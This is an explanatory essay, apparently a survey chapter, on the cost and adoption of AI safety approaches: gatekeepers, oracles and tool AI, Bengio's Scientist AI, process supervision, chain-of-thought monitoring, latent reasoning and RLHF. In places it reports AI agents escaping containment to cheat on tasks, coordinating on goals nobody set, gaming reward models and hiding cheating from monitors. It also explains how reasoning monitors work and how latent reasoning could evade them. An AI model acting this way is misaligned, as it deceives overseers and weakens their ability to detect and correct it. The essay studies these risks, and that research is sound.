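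Another commenter asked Omohundro whether anyone could prove that a system like the human brain would always do something safe. Omohundro replied that his focus was on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. The commenter agreed that this could be useful but pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. ARIA later turned to much the same goal as Omohundro, which requires proof that a particular target can resist an AI but not that the AI is harmless.

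### From rival system to component

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, which was meant to test whether guaranteed AI performs worse than mainstream AI, before anyone had built a system to compare. Its change of course is therefore not evidence that guaranteed AI performs worse. The objections about world models and specifications did not stop the programme either, since Dalrymple said he still believed in its vision as much as before.

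However, the design was displaced as a rival way of deploying AI. The original plan needed specialised AI, a demonstration in a physical industry and international agreement to use gatekeepers. Within about six months, ARIA had dropped the specialised AI, postponed the demonstration and judged the agreement less likely.

The tools could still become part of the dominant systems. ARIA is making them open source, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them for training, much as Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof. Proof checkers are already used this way, but ARIA's more distinctive tools, for writing and auditing world models, have not yet been put to comparable use.

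A gatekeeper was meant to limit what a powerful AI could do, but a verified firewall does not limit the AI that wrote it. Ammann accepts that the new plan still depends partly on how well other people's alignment methods work, and says it is an open question whether the leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

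## AI designed to answer questions and not to act

A gatekeeper would have let a powerful AI act, but only within verified limits. Other researchers have proposed AI that takes no actions. It answers questions or makes predictions, and people decide how to use the answers and predictions. This differs from an agent, which takes actions over many steps to reach a goal.

### Oracles, tools and services

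An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered how people might control a superintelligent oracle. An oracle can't operate machinery or move money, so it can't do harm directly. But it may still have goals, and it could pursue them through answers that manipulate people. For example, if its reward depended on answering correctly, it might steer its users towards easy questions. The researchers thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

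In a 2012 essay, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI as a "tool" without goals, along the lines of Google Maps. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then takes it, while a tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who can use or ignore it. Google Maps scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and it has no aim that tricking the driver would serve. If it misunderstands the question, the driver can reject the bad suggestion.

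Restricting an AI to answering questions only works if it doesn't choose its wording for the effect on the reader. In the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one participant imagined a medical program that got rid of a disease by sending the patient a report so frightening that it killed them. Another replied that a tool would separate finding the answer from deciding how to present it.

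*Tools want to become agents* raised the separate problem that a tool AI could honestly advise its owner to turn it into an agent, because the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of everything the owner controls, including the AI itself.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a particular job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Together they could do everything people want from a general superintelligence, including developing better AI. Some of the services could take actions, but the proposal removes the single agent with broad, long-term goals, and with it the danger that one system pursues its own plan across all the work people give it.

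### Why tools tend to lose to agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be better products than tools and would also learn better.

Agents have a commercial advantage because customers want the job done. People who ask Google Maps for directions want to arrive, and many would rather not drive. A person who has to approve every step also slows the system down. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to do a job and a person takes 6 minutes to check it. Removing the check cuts the total time by only 9 percent. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 6.6 minutes with the check and 0.6 without it, so removing the person makes the system 11 times as fast.

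The human check may also become less useful. Gwern's example was "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Agents can learn more efficiently by choosing what to compute and which data to collect. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a part starts to fail, and there are 1,000 possible settings. A program that chooses its own tests needs about 10, because each test can halve the remaining range. A program that receives results from random settings needs about 1,500 on average before it has seen the two settings on either side of the answer. The gains in real research are usually smaller, but Gwern listed many examples, such as trials that stop early once the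 result is clear and neural networks that focus on the most relevant parts of an input.

Gwern also gave a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool and do better whenever an action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and it compares only performance. An agent that could behave like a harmless tool might not do so, which is why people wanted tools.

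### How language models became agents

Large language models are a good test of Gwern's argument because they began as predictors. Developers trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word in human-written text, and it could do little except write. But it could imitate people pursuing goals, which persuaded Gwern that a system trained only to predict could contain something like an agent.

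Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that developers have since added reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. They use it to teach models to reason before answering, act through software, and behave in ways that human raters approve of. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies are making their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

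The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours, with the later figure measured on a newer and harder set of tasks. A tool that waits for a person after every step can't offer customers that much unattended work.

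There is also evidence for Gwern's point about learning. A model that reasons before it answers is choosing its own computations, which may partly explain why the reasoning model o1-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on the capability scale used by Ho and colleagues, though the two models also differed in other ways. But a system that only answers questions could keep some of this benefit, because the reasoning happens before the model does anything in the outside world. Models also still see most of their data while learning to predict, as Bengio noted.

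The shift to agents created safety problems. In 2026, agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated on goals nobody had given them, and by mid-October OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

Developers moved away from tool AI for the most capable systems, though it is still used in niches such as route planning. Drexler's specialised services did not become dominant either, because the same few general models now write code, translate documents and prove theorems. He was closer to right about how people use these models, since most of the tasks people give them have a clear end.

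### Scientist AI

Bengio has proposed going back to prediction with a different kind of training. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Also in 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described a "Scientist AI" with one component, a world model, that generates theories to explain data and another that uses them to answer questions. LawZero aims to make the system highly intelligent while limiting its ability to act and its tendency to pursue goals.

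*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed design and a mathematical safety argument. According to the paper, ordinary language models can acquire goals by imitating text from people who had goals, and through training that rewards answers for their effect on human raters. The design is meant to avoid both.

Before training, a program converts every text into statements that are either true or false. Most of these statements record only that someone said something. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that this claim appeared in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. The system must treat the truth of a recorded claim as an unknown that might help explain why someone made it.

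Suppose the system starts with a 20 percent belief that a company's new drug works, and the company then announces that it does. If the company would make this announcement 95 percent of the time when a drug works and 60 percent of the time when it doesn't, the probability rises only to 28 percent. Suppose an independent laboratory then agrees with the company. If the laboratory reports success for 90 percent of working drugs and 10 percent of useless ones, the probability rises to 78 percent. A model trained to imitate text might instead learn to repeat the announcement because many articles had copied it.

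The labelling has to work on a huge amount of text, and Bengio and colleagues list requirements for it but give no finished algorithm. Guide Labs faced a similar problem with its concept labels and used other models to produce them. Errors would matter more in Bengio and colleagues' design, because the system must accept any claim labelled as a fact, even a false one.

**Estimating probabilities.** The training target for a question about *y*, given some context *x*, is the Bayesian posterior

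*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *D*ₙ is the labelled dataset and *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned to possible causal models of the world before seeing any data. The prior could favour models with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate it. "Honest" in this design means that the Predictor reports its best estimate, which can still be wrong, regardless of what the answer will cause.

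A second network, the Explainer, helps with hard questions by suggesting unknown facts that might matter. Asked whether a bridge will close next winter, it might suggest that the steel has corroded. If the Predictor puts the chance of corrosion at 30 percent, and the chance of closure at 80 percent with corrosion and 10 percent without, the answer is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The user can inspect the suggested facts as well as the final number. But the network could also rely on something it doesn't express in words, so the explanation may be incomplete.

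Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people see it. This matters because some predictions can cause what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing if the published forecast is 2 percent, but a 90 percent chance if the forecast is 90 percent, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true could teach a system to cause bank failures, since they would be easy to predict.

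Bengio and colleagues rule this out by training on a fixed dataset and choosing between versions of the Predictor using only that data. The Predictor can still learn how forecasts affect banks and estimate what would happen after each possible forecast. Here, forecasts of 2 and 90 percent are both consistent. Ordinary code outside the network chooses between them using rules that people can audit, and it could pick the less harmful one. Later events can enter the dataset for a future version, but only as new observations.

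### How the guardrail withholds answers

Before releasing an answer, the system asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if it gives the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm would rise by at least a threshold *α*:

logit *Q*(harm | answer) − logit *Q*(harm | no answer) ≥ *α*

*Q* is the Predictor's estimate, and logit turns a probability into log-odds. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 3 in 10,000 with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, so with *α* set at 0.5 the system would not give the answer.

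The rule depends on silence being safe, which may be false for someone asking about a medical emergency. It can also miss harm that builds up over many answers. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, every one would pass, but if the effects added up, the risk would grow from 0.01 percent to about 1.5 percent. The safety argument therefore needs a separate assumption that an ideal Predictor using this rule would keep the total risk acceptable.

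### What the 2026 theorem proves

The theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose released answers raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, even with the guardrail. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The networks that could result from random starting weights can be grouped by their training error, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

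The proof takes only a few lines because the difficult part is in the assumptions. The theorem requires *C* to be finite but places no cap on its size. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were a million, the limit would be 100 percent, so the theorem would provide no reassurance.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users might require it to approve 100 bad replies to each. If 1 percent of networks made each of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

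They present this figure only as an illustration, and it is doubtful that the mistakes are independent. A network that wrongly treats agreeing with delusions as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If 1 percent of networks did this, the share would be 1 percent. The theorem allows for such cases, because *R* is the true share whatever the cause, but they make it harder to believe that *R* is very small.

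The argument for a small *C* is that training has no signal pointing towards harmful outcomes, so it could favour dangerous networks only by accident. This is plausible and rules out the most obvious route to a scheming predictor. But nobody can directly calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could disprove an optimistic estimate by finding many dangerous networks with similar training error, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

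The theorem does not cover human misuse, honest mistakes, attacks through malicious questions, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior, which may itself underestimate a hazard that barely appears in the data.

### Accuracy, safety and competitiveness

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, "meaning there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is reasonable if the comparison is between more and less accurate versions of the same Predictor. A more accurate version estimates harm better, so its guardrail works better, and training penalises the errors that deception would require.

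The alignment tax depends on a comparison with other kinds of AI, which the theorem does not cover. Bengio and colleagues say that competitive performance depends on separate assumptions, namely that training gets close to the ideal posterior and that the Predictor understands factual questions in subjects where it has mostly seen people's claims. They argue that labelling text adds information without removing any, so a good Predictor could in principle also do what an ordinary language model does. They have not tested this with a trained system.

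Training could also be expensive because the design doesn't start from an existing language model. LawZero would need to label a very large dataset and train a new network on it. Experiments that adapt an existing model could provide evidence about accuracy, but that model would already have learned to imitate people, which the design is supposed to prevent.

Gwern's argument about learning raises a further doubt, because a system that can't run experiments may struggle to tell causes from coincidences. Its dataset would include the results of past experiments, but these would help less with new questions than with familiar ones. Bengio and colleagues answer that separate, auditable code could search databases, run programs and feed the results to the Predictor. Any learned part that chose these actions would have to aim at better predictions, not at effects in the world. This could recover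 some of an agent's advantage, but the design would not allow training the Predictor itself through trial and error in the world, the method developers have used to produce the longest time horizons.

### A guardrail for other companies' agents

LawZero's first planned product, the Predictor, would work alongside agents. It would estimate whether an action by a system such as Claude or Gemini could cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. A company could then keep its agent's abilities, and its only added expense would be the monitoring. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product. One LawZero executive hoped to work with companies such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere, and thought LawZero might eventually build a rival to ChatGPT.

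The 2026 paper does not present a trained Scientist AI. The experiments on LawZero's research page use existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, and test whether those models can detect changes to their own internal values. In *LawZero advances safe-by-design AI with support from NVIDIA*, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources for training and testing the core components at scale. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

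A guardrail could be easier to sell than a replacement for agents, but it would still need to assess the agents' actions accurately. A Predictor a year behind the best models might fail to detect that a harmless-looking piece of code was the first step of an attack. The guardrail would also have to avoid false alarms. If it wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless actions, and the errors were independent, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would have an 87 percent chance of at least one interruption. Even at 0.1 percent, the chance would be 18 percent.

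## Reasoning in steps that people can read

Each of Drexler's services would have had a clearly defined job, but the network doing it could still have been opaque. Ought, a non-profit AI lab in San Francisco, wanted people to be able to understand the steps inside the job as well. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasted two ways of building AI. Developers can supervise outcomes by adjusting a system until its results are good, or supervise process by building the system from small steps that each make sense on their own.

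Ought's example was finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A process-based system would list the relevant studies and assess each one by the same criteria, such as whether it was a randomised trial and whether the participants resembled that person. It would discard those that didn't meet the criteria and summarise the rest. Someone could check any of these steps without already knowing the right answer.

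Ought claimed that this approach would be both safer and more capable. A system trained on outcomes learns to make its results look good, and a clever one might do so by tampering with the measurements. If nobody trains on the results, the system has no such measurement to game. The approach would also be more useful for questions whose answers arrive too late to train on, such as what effects a policy will have over 30 years.

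That second argument doesn't cover tasks with quick, measurable results. For those, Ought accepted that developers can almost always raise a given score by training all the parts together, which changes each part until nobody can interpret it on its own. Ought also acknowledged that networks trained this way had already outperformed structured systems for vision and language.

Ought built its ideas into Elicit, a research assistant that finds papers and extracts their findings in a sequence of steps modelled on systematic reviews. In 2023 it spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, run by Ought's leaders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. Elicit's customers are mostly researchers whose reputations depend on the claims they repeat. They are therefore paying partly for a process they can check, although opaque language models carry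 out the individual steps.

### One sum marked in two ways

Developers can also apply the idea to the reasoning of a single language model. Suppose an adult ticket costs £6 and a child's ticket costs £4, and the question is what two adults and three children pay. A model writes two solutions:

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The adults pay 2 × 6 = 12 | The adults pay 2 × 6 = 12 |
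| Step 2 | The children pay as much as the adults, so 12 | The children pay 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Step 3 | 12 + 12 = 24 | 12 + 12 = 22 |
| Outcome supervision | Correct | Wrong |
| Process supervision | Step 2 is wrong | Step 3 is wrong |

Outcome supervision rewards solution A, although the same reasoning would fail if there were a fourth child. It penalises solution B without showing that only the last step was wrong. Process supervision gives more precise feedback on both, but somebody has to mark every step.

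### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared the two methods. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. They mostly saw wrong solutions that had received high scores from the latest version of the reward model, a separate model that rates solutions. The training data contained 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

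The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was right, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. If it gave the steps of solution A probabilities of 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95, the score would be 0.28. A second reward model learned only from final answers.

For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked its favourite. The process-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, and the outcome-trained one for about 72 percent. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the relative improvement at about 8 percent. The researchers also used recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per problem:

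| Exam | Problems | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax". They thought it was safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, and in their experiments it also gave better results.

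The two large reward models had learned from different data, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large process-trained model in place of human labellers. Process supervision gave better results with every amount of data they tried. This is good evidence that process supervision helps in choosing between finished solutions in mathematics. However, the researchers never used either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their claim about the tax also leaves out the cost of labelling. A program can check a final answer at almost no cost, while people had to mark hundreds of thousands of steps. In Hubinger's terms, process supervision did well on performance competitiveness and badly on training competitiveness.

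### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to final answers

OpenAI was already working on a different approach. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, recalled in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023, around the time Lightman and colleagues published, the company got the first results that gave it confidence in training reasoning models at scale. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but disclosed little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full method in January 2025.

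DeepSeek began with a model called R1-Zero. For each problem, the model wrote a group of solutions, and a program rewarded those that had the right answer and followed the required format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the checks, which included comparing the answer with the known one or running the model's code. Training then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

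advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every step of a correct solution more likely, including any bad steps. But over many problems, correct solutions contain useful habits more often than bad habits. R1-Zero learned to find and fix its own mistakes without any reward for doing so.

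DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, and listed this among its unsuccessful attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes its reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is right. Using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", because the trained model learns to write steps that the judge scores highly. The judge then needs retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that in mathematics and programming, checking the final answer gives a model enough to learn from.

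Consistent with the OpenAI study, DeepSeek found step-level reward models good at ranking finished answers, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested. Problems arose when DeepSeek trained another model against them for a long time. In mathematics, steps were easier to game than outcomes, the reverse of what Ought had expected, because a wrong final number can be checked against the right one, while a bad step can be wrongly judged correct.

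Researchers have since found cheaper ways to label steps without paying people to do it. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies step-level supervision to mathematics problems with images, describes a common one. A program has the model continue from a given step many times, then scores the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. This method would give solution A's faulty second step a high score, since nearly every continuation would still arrive at 24. It therefore brings back part of the weakness that process supervision was supposed to remove.

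Step-level rewards still have a small role in research on mathematical reasoning and in choosing between finished answers. They may also be useful where no program can check the result, as in creative writing. Leading companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much they use such rewards in 2026.

### Why the reasoning is still in words

Reasoning models write much of their reasoning in ordinary language, even when training rewards only their final answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A language model passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers, and it can only send a result from the top back to the bottom by writing a word and then reading it. Any sufficiently long calculation must therefore pass through the written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. The words usually have their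 normal meanings because the model first learned language from human writing.

Readable reasoning became standard because it made models more capable, but it also helps with safety. A second model can monitor this reasoning, called the chain of thought, and alert people to anything suspicious. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before cheating. Training that rewards only the answer does not penalize a model for writing such things. However, a chain of thought can omit or misstate what produced an answer, so the absence of anything suspicious doesn't prove that the model behaved well.

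*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, rates a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 95 percent would score 0.76. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitors that can read the reasoning can be far more effective than those that see only actions and final answers.

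Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called monitoring a model's reasoning a "fragile" opportunity. With enough training on final answers, the reasoning could drift away from English. A penalty for length could make the model skip steps needed for monitoring. If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model could learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour. Process supervision, once promoted for its safety, acts on the reasoning directly, so it could weaken monitoring, a newer safeguard. Korbak and colleagues thought process supervision might still be worth using if it improved a model's behaviour enough.

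### Reasoning in vectors

Text carries much less information than a model's internal vectors can hold. A model that chooses each word or word fragment from a list of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits of information with each choice. The internal vector it uses to make that choice might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits, although the model won't use all of that capacity.

In latent reasoning, a model passes such vectors to itself instead of words. Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced an influential version called Coconut in December 2024. While reasoning, their model feeds the vector from its top layer straight back into its bottom layer without choosing a word. It then writes the final answer in words. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written sentence usually states only one.

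Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On a set of logic puzzles it got 97 percent right, compared with 77.5 percent for reasoning in text. On school mathematics it got only 34 percent, compared with 43 percent for text. It was more efficient to run, using about 8 reasoning steps on the mathematics problems where the text version used 25 words or word fragments. Training was slow because each vector depends on the one before, so the program can't calculate them all in parallel. These results are too old, and GPT-2 is too small, to show how a large latent model would compare with the best text reasoners of 2026.

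A less drastic method, called recurrent depth, repeats some of the model's layers before the model writes each word. Hashim (2026) explained in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the method is commercially appealing because it lets a smaller, cheaper model do more. According to *The Information*, OpenAI used it in GPT-6 Astra, which was released in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

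Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and did not deny that it used recurrence. Depth means how many calculations a model can do in sequence before it has to write something down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure this. Roughly, a model with 100 layers has a depth of 100. Running every layer twice would raise that to 200, and passing 50 vectors in a row instead, as Coconut does, would raise it to 5,000.

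By this measure Astra is much closer to an ordinary model than to Coconut, and it probably still has to write out long calculations. But a small change in depth doesn't guarantee that monitoring works as well as before. In Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

Avoiding new architectures would not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links part of the decline to perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts text. Models with lower perplexity predict text better and can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects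 further evidence of this link. Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is unusually good at unwritten reasoning fits this pattern.

OpenAI was more optimistic in March 2026, when *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. It used imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If that is right, developers will have to give up more of the improvements that make new models better in order to keep reasoning readable.

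### What developers have paid and promised

DeepSeek accepted a small, measured loss in performance to make R1's reasoning easier to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reasoning of R1-Zero, an earlier version, was hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished R1, the company used thousands of readable examples and added a reward for sticking to one language. The reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" (quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*). DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred reasoning they could read, and did not present it as a way to catch misbehaviour.

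In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured a drawback more closely related to safety. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to reason more briefly, which makes it cheaper to run. They then retrained it to make its reasoning more informative. The reward compares the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning with the answer's average probability after all the reasoning sampled for the same question. If these are 80 and 20 percent, the reward is ln 4, or 1.39, divided by the length of the answer. The reward is zero for reasoning that would suit any answer equally well.

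Another language model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. The scores after retraining are calculated from the share of the loss that the researchers say they recovered.

| Test | Original model | After shortening | After retraining | Savings in length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 82% |
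| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 73% |

On the science questions, giving up a fifth of the savings recovered more than half of the lost readability. Accuracy on the other two tests did not fall. The method worked less well on a small model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. Retraining raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, so the monitor still missed most of it.

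Particle.news' *OpenAI Publishes Framework Showing Chain‑of‑Thought Monitoring Bests Output‑Only Oversight* reports that OpenAI found longer reasoning easier to monitor, so developers can also improve oversight by using more computing power when a model runs.

Public promises have mostly been about measuring and reporting monitorability. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to test it, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. They did not ask for a commitment to preserve monitorability at any cost, partly because that might rule out better safety methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki, one of Korbak's co-authors, has since warned against a race into unmonitorability. Under a European Union code of practice, developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

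In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues called monitorability "an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy" in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, and OpenAI released many of its tests for others to use. A few months later, OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability, as Korbak and colleagues had asked, but still released the model. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are now both discussing how to move beyond monitoring written reasoning. OpenAI may have given up some capability by limiting Astra's depth, but Pachocki's reply did not include an estimate of how much.

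## Alignment training that also made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better. It came out of safety research, became standard practice within about six years, and is the clearest case of adoption among the approaches compared here.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed reinforcement learning from human feedback for tasks whose goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). A programmer who wants a robot to clean a table has to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensors, and a robot that maximises a slightly wrong definition may do something nobody wanted. The researchers linked this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from people's values. In their experiments, people watched pairs of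 video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
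2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by models. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. The model from step 1 answered 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely.

For each comparison, the reward model *r* learns by minimising

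−ln *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ is the answer people preferred and *y*₂ is the other one. The function *σ* converts the difference in scores into a probability. If two answers score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first 73 percent of the time.

Step 3 maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln(*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*))] + *γ* E[ln *π*(*z*)]

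The first part is the average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the step 1 model. *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability the step 1 model gave it. The reward model is only reliable for answers like the ones people ranked, so without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. With *β* at 0.02, making an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was under the step 1 model lowers its score by 0.14 points.

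The last part of the formula rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text, *z*, from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI added it after finding that training without it made the model worse on some standard tests.

### InstructGPT's gains and losses

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. They still chose it 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

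Most of the test prompts came from customers using earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But contractors also preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, as did a second group of contractors who had supplied none of the training data.

The losses showed up on academic tests. These are scores for the largest models, with a few worked examples in the prompt except where stated:

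| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples in the prompt | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining data removed most of the performance loss from alignment training, but a large loss remained on DROP when the prompt contained no examples. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore a small model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it lowered the reward.

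The final training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations a second. Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a "low-tax alignment technique" and warned that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted.

InstructGPT was safer only in a limited sense. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training, and the model usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

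### Small models lost and large models gained

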